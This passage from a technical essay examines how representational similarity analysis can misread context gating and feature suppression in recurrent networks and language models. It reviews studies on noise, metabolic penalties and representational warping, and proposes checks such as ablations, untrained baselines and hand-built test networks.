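Rescaling weights alone can change the apparent strength of a gate. Suppose a layer's ungated units separate the levels of either feature by 2, and its gated units separate the levels of the relevant feature by a further 2 in a perpendicular direction. The relevant distance is then 2.8 and the irrelevant distance is 2. Tripling the incoming weights of the gated units and dividing their outgoing weights by three raises the relevant distance to 6.3 but leaves the irrelevant distance and every output unchanged. The irrelevant distance therefore falls from 71% to 32% of the relevant distance.

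Trained networks still tend to develop similar geometries. Braun and colleagues found that, in linear networks, the solution with the smallest weights has a unique similarity matrix and drops input directions that the task never uses. Random noise in the weights also favours solutions with a unique matrix, but noise in the inputs does not. Small initial weights and penalties on large weights may therefore explain why the rich networks of Flesch and colleagues converged on similar geometries. An RDM is more informative about networks trained with such constraints than about networks in general.

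*Contravariance Theory* (2026) similarly splits a similarity matrix into a core that the task determines and a remainder that can change without affecting task performance. Standard RSA does not separate the two, so two networks can share the same core and still have different RDMs.

### When irrelevant features disappear

Accuracy alone gives a network little reason to suppress a feature that it can ignore at the output. In *Effects of noise and metabolic cost on cortical task representations*, Stroud, Wojcik and colleagues tested two other pressures in recurrent networks of 50 rectified units. They varied the noise in each unit and added a penalty on activity:

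loss = error in the answer + (λ/2) · sum of squared firing rates over the trial

The networks saw a colour, then a shape that was either thick or thin. The answer depended on the combination of colour and shape. Width never mattered, and colour could be ignored until the shape appeared. Stroud and colleagues measured how well a linear decoder could read these features while they were irrelevant:

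| Training condition | Colour, before it was needed | Width, never needed |
|---|---|---|
| Low noise, low penalty | High | High |
| High noise, low penalty | High | Low |
| Medium noise, medium penalty | Low | Low |

All three kinds of network performed about equally well. Suppression therefore depended on the disadvantage of keeping irrelevant activity, not on whether the task could be solved without suppression. With noise, irrelevant activity can interfere with the relevant signal, and the penalty discourages all activity.

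Width was not easier to decode than early colour in any setting, and neither feature disappeared completely. Colour is the closer comparison for context gating because the network must use it at some point. These results suggest that features relevant in another context should be better preserved than features that are never relevant.

Large initial input weights had a similar effect to low noise, and kept all the features easy to decode throughout learning. This is consistent with the results from Flesch and colleagues' lazy networks. The comparison with monkey prefrontal cortex is weaker, and in its assessment of the paper, eLife rated the evidence that the brain uses the same mechanism as "incomplete".

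The time of measurement matters as well. Pellegrino and Chadwick (2025), in *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations*, trained a recurrent network to report the sign of one of two noisy inputs, depending on context. They measured how strongly the activity **x** responds to a small change in input u:

sensitivity = ‖∂**x**/∂u‖²

Multiplying this measure by the square of a small change in the input gives the squared distance between the two resulting patterns, so it is a local version of an RDM entry. Early in the trial, the network was about equally sensitive to both inputs. By the time it answered, its sensitivity to the irrelevant input had fallen sharply, and the relevant direction had stretched around the decision boundary.

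A growing answer signal would produce that stretching, since the answer flips at the boundary. Part of the relative compression may therefore come from the output. Pellegrino and Chadwick report that the irrelevant component itself decreased, which an answer signal does not explain, although they normalised some of their measures. Plotting both sensitivities on one absolute scale would show how much each contributed.

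Both inputs reached the network at similar strength, and the recurrent dynamics then shrank the irrelevant one, so the network does not fit neatly into either early gating or late selection. An RDM would have looked like a grid at the start of the trial and shown compression at the end. Pellegrino and Chadwick also note that networks with different connections can have the same geometry, so the final RDM would not identify the mechanism.

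### Feature suppression in language models

Current language models process text from left to right, so activity at one word cannot depend on later words. If a prompt describes an object and then asks about its colour or shape, the question cannot gate the features represented at the words in the description. Gating can appear there only if the question comes first. An absence of compression is therefore evidence against gating only if the order of the prompt and the position of the measurement allow the question to affect the measured activity.

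*The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) studied questions whose answer did not depend on some added text. Irrelevant content could also coexist with answer-supporting information at the final position, where the model produces its answer. Ignoring the unrelated words at that position did not remove what they had already contributed to the residual stream.

*Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) tested whether context changes the effect of a fixed internal signal. Gemma and Qwen models judged whether two statements were both true, so the second statement determined the answer only when the first was true. The same displacement, representing the second statement, was added to the model's activity whether or not that statement determined the answer. In both models, a later component responded more strongly when it did.

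Since the added signal was identical, the difference must have arisen after it entered, as late selection predicts. But a larger response to any disturbance could produce the same difference, so the study also scrambled the displacement without changing its length. After subtracting the effect of these controls in Gemma, the difference was positive for one of the two facts (0.032) and slightly negative for the other (−0.005). The evidence for selection of the fact itself is therefore mixed.

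Orthogonality between tasks is not evidence of compression within them. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (2026) reports that language models use subspaces with little overlap for different tasks about numbers. But the canonical correlations between those subspaces were typically 0.80 to 0.90, so much of the structure among the numbers was preserved across tasks.

*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) is the most detailed study of context geometry in language models, but it addresses a different question. It tested 11 Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models learned which of two responses went with each of four made-up words. From time to time, all the correct responses reversed without warning. A model that had learned this structure could infer from one error that the correct responses to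 the other three words had reversed too.

Zeng and Wang compared sessions in which the models made this inference with sessions in which they did not. They trained a decoder to tell the two contexts apart in some conditions and tested it in others. Its accuracy was 67% with inference and 58% without. With inference, the direction of the difference between contexts was also more consistent across conditions (average cosine 0.55, compared with 0.47 without).

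The result held without the dimensions that responded most strongly to context, response or outcome, so a few highly tuned dimensions were not responsible. It also held with the overall length of the activity vectors matched. The context geometry was weaker on error trials, which links it to success on individual trials.

In this task, a response signal hides the geometry rather than imitating it. Each word requires opposite responses in the two contexts, so the difference between its two patterns contains a response signal as well as a context signal. If context is coded as ±1 and response as ±3, the difference is (2, 6) for a word that switches from left to right and (2, −6) for one that switches from right to left. The cosine between these differences is −0.8, even though their context signals are identical. Removing the response axis raises it to 1. Zeng and Wang found a change in this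 direction when they removed the dimensions for stimulus, response and outcome, but not when they removed the same number of random dimensions.

The study does not test context gating, because the word always matters and no feature becomes irrelevant. In the second intervention, Zeng and Wang trained the models to make certain directions in their activity more parallel, without training them on the task's text, and the share of sessions with inference rose from 16.2% to 43.2%. This result is hard to interpret because the training objective grouped the activity by the true context and the correct response, so the models may have benefited from these labels instead of from the geometry. Repeating the training with shuffled labels would help to separate these two explanations.

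A researcher could test gating directly by putting a question before a fixed description of an object and changing only which feature the question asks about. They could then compare the distance between "red" and "blue" when the question is about colour, when it is about shape and when it is about neither.

### Checks that a network permits

An untrained copy of the network has not learned to treat relevant and irrelevant features differently. If its RDM already separates one feature more strongly in both contexts, the difference comes from the inputs. The comparison also matters for orthogonality, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two of them typically has a magnitude of about 0.016. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) followed a transformer through training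 and found that its two task subspaces were not orthogonal until later in training, so the number of dimensions alone cannot explain their orthogonality.

A trained network also allows the neutral measurement that the human and monkey experiments lacked. Turning off both context inputs in the four-unit example gives a distance of 1.4 for both x and y. In context A, the distance is 2.8 for x and 0 for y. Context A therefore amplifies x as well as suppressing y. However, the network was not trained on this neutral input, so its response may be unusual.

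In the ungated layer with a shared answer axis, projecting out that axis removes the false compression, as projecting out the saccade axis does in the monkey example. With separate answer axes, removing only the direction of the readout weights reduces the relevant distance from 6.3 to 4.7 and leaves the irrelevant distance at 2. The two features look equal only after both axes are removed.

In the four-unit gated network, removing the readout direction reduces the relevant distance from 2.8 to 2 and leaves the irrelevant distance at 0, so the compression is real. But the removal also makes the axes for x and y, which were perpendicular, point in exactly opposite directions. Orthogonality should therefore be measured before the readout direction is removed, and compression afterwards.

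An ungated layer with separate answer signals can have the same RDM as a layer that mixes gated and ungated units. Ablating the activity that carries both features can distinguish the two. Performance should collapse if the network computes its answer from that activity. If the network uses the gated units instead, performance should stay high, as it did in the rich networks of Flesch and colleagues. Langdon and Engel's perturbations of trained networks served a similar purpose.

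An ablation has to remove enough dimensions to show whether a network uses a feature. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) trained recurrent networks on the task of Mante and colleagues. Single axes for motion and colour accounted for about three quarters of the variance in those features, and the two axes were nearly perpendicular. But the networks needed larger subspaces, because the selective damage to one task increased until the removed subspace had about 15 to 20 of the 256 dimensions. Removing only one axis could have suggested, wrongly, that the network did not use the feature.

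*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) distinguishes what a direction represents from what is necessary for the model, and uses a different intervention for each. For gating, this means a compressed feature may still be necessary.

Researchers also need to test the analysis itself on networks whose structure they have chosen. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) did this for a measure of how language models represent words. Before interpreting the measure, it trained models of different sizes on an artificial language of 600 tokens, built so that the strength of each effect could be set, including to zero.

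The hand-set weights from the Hebbian follow-up define a network with a known context gate. A comparison network would keep both features intact and add an answer signal, first on a shared axis and then on separate ones. The researcher could increase the signal's strength from 0 to 3 and record the strength at which the analysis first shows compression.
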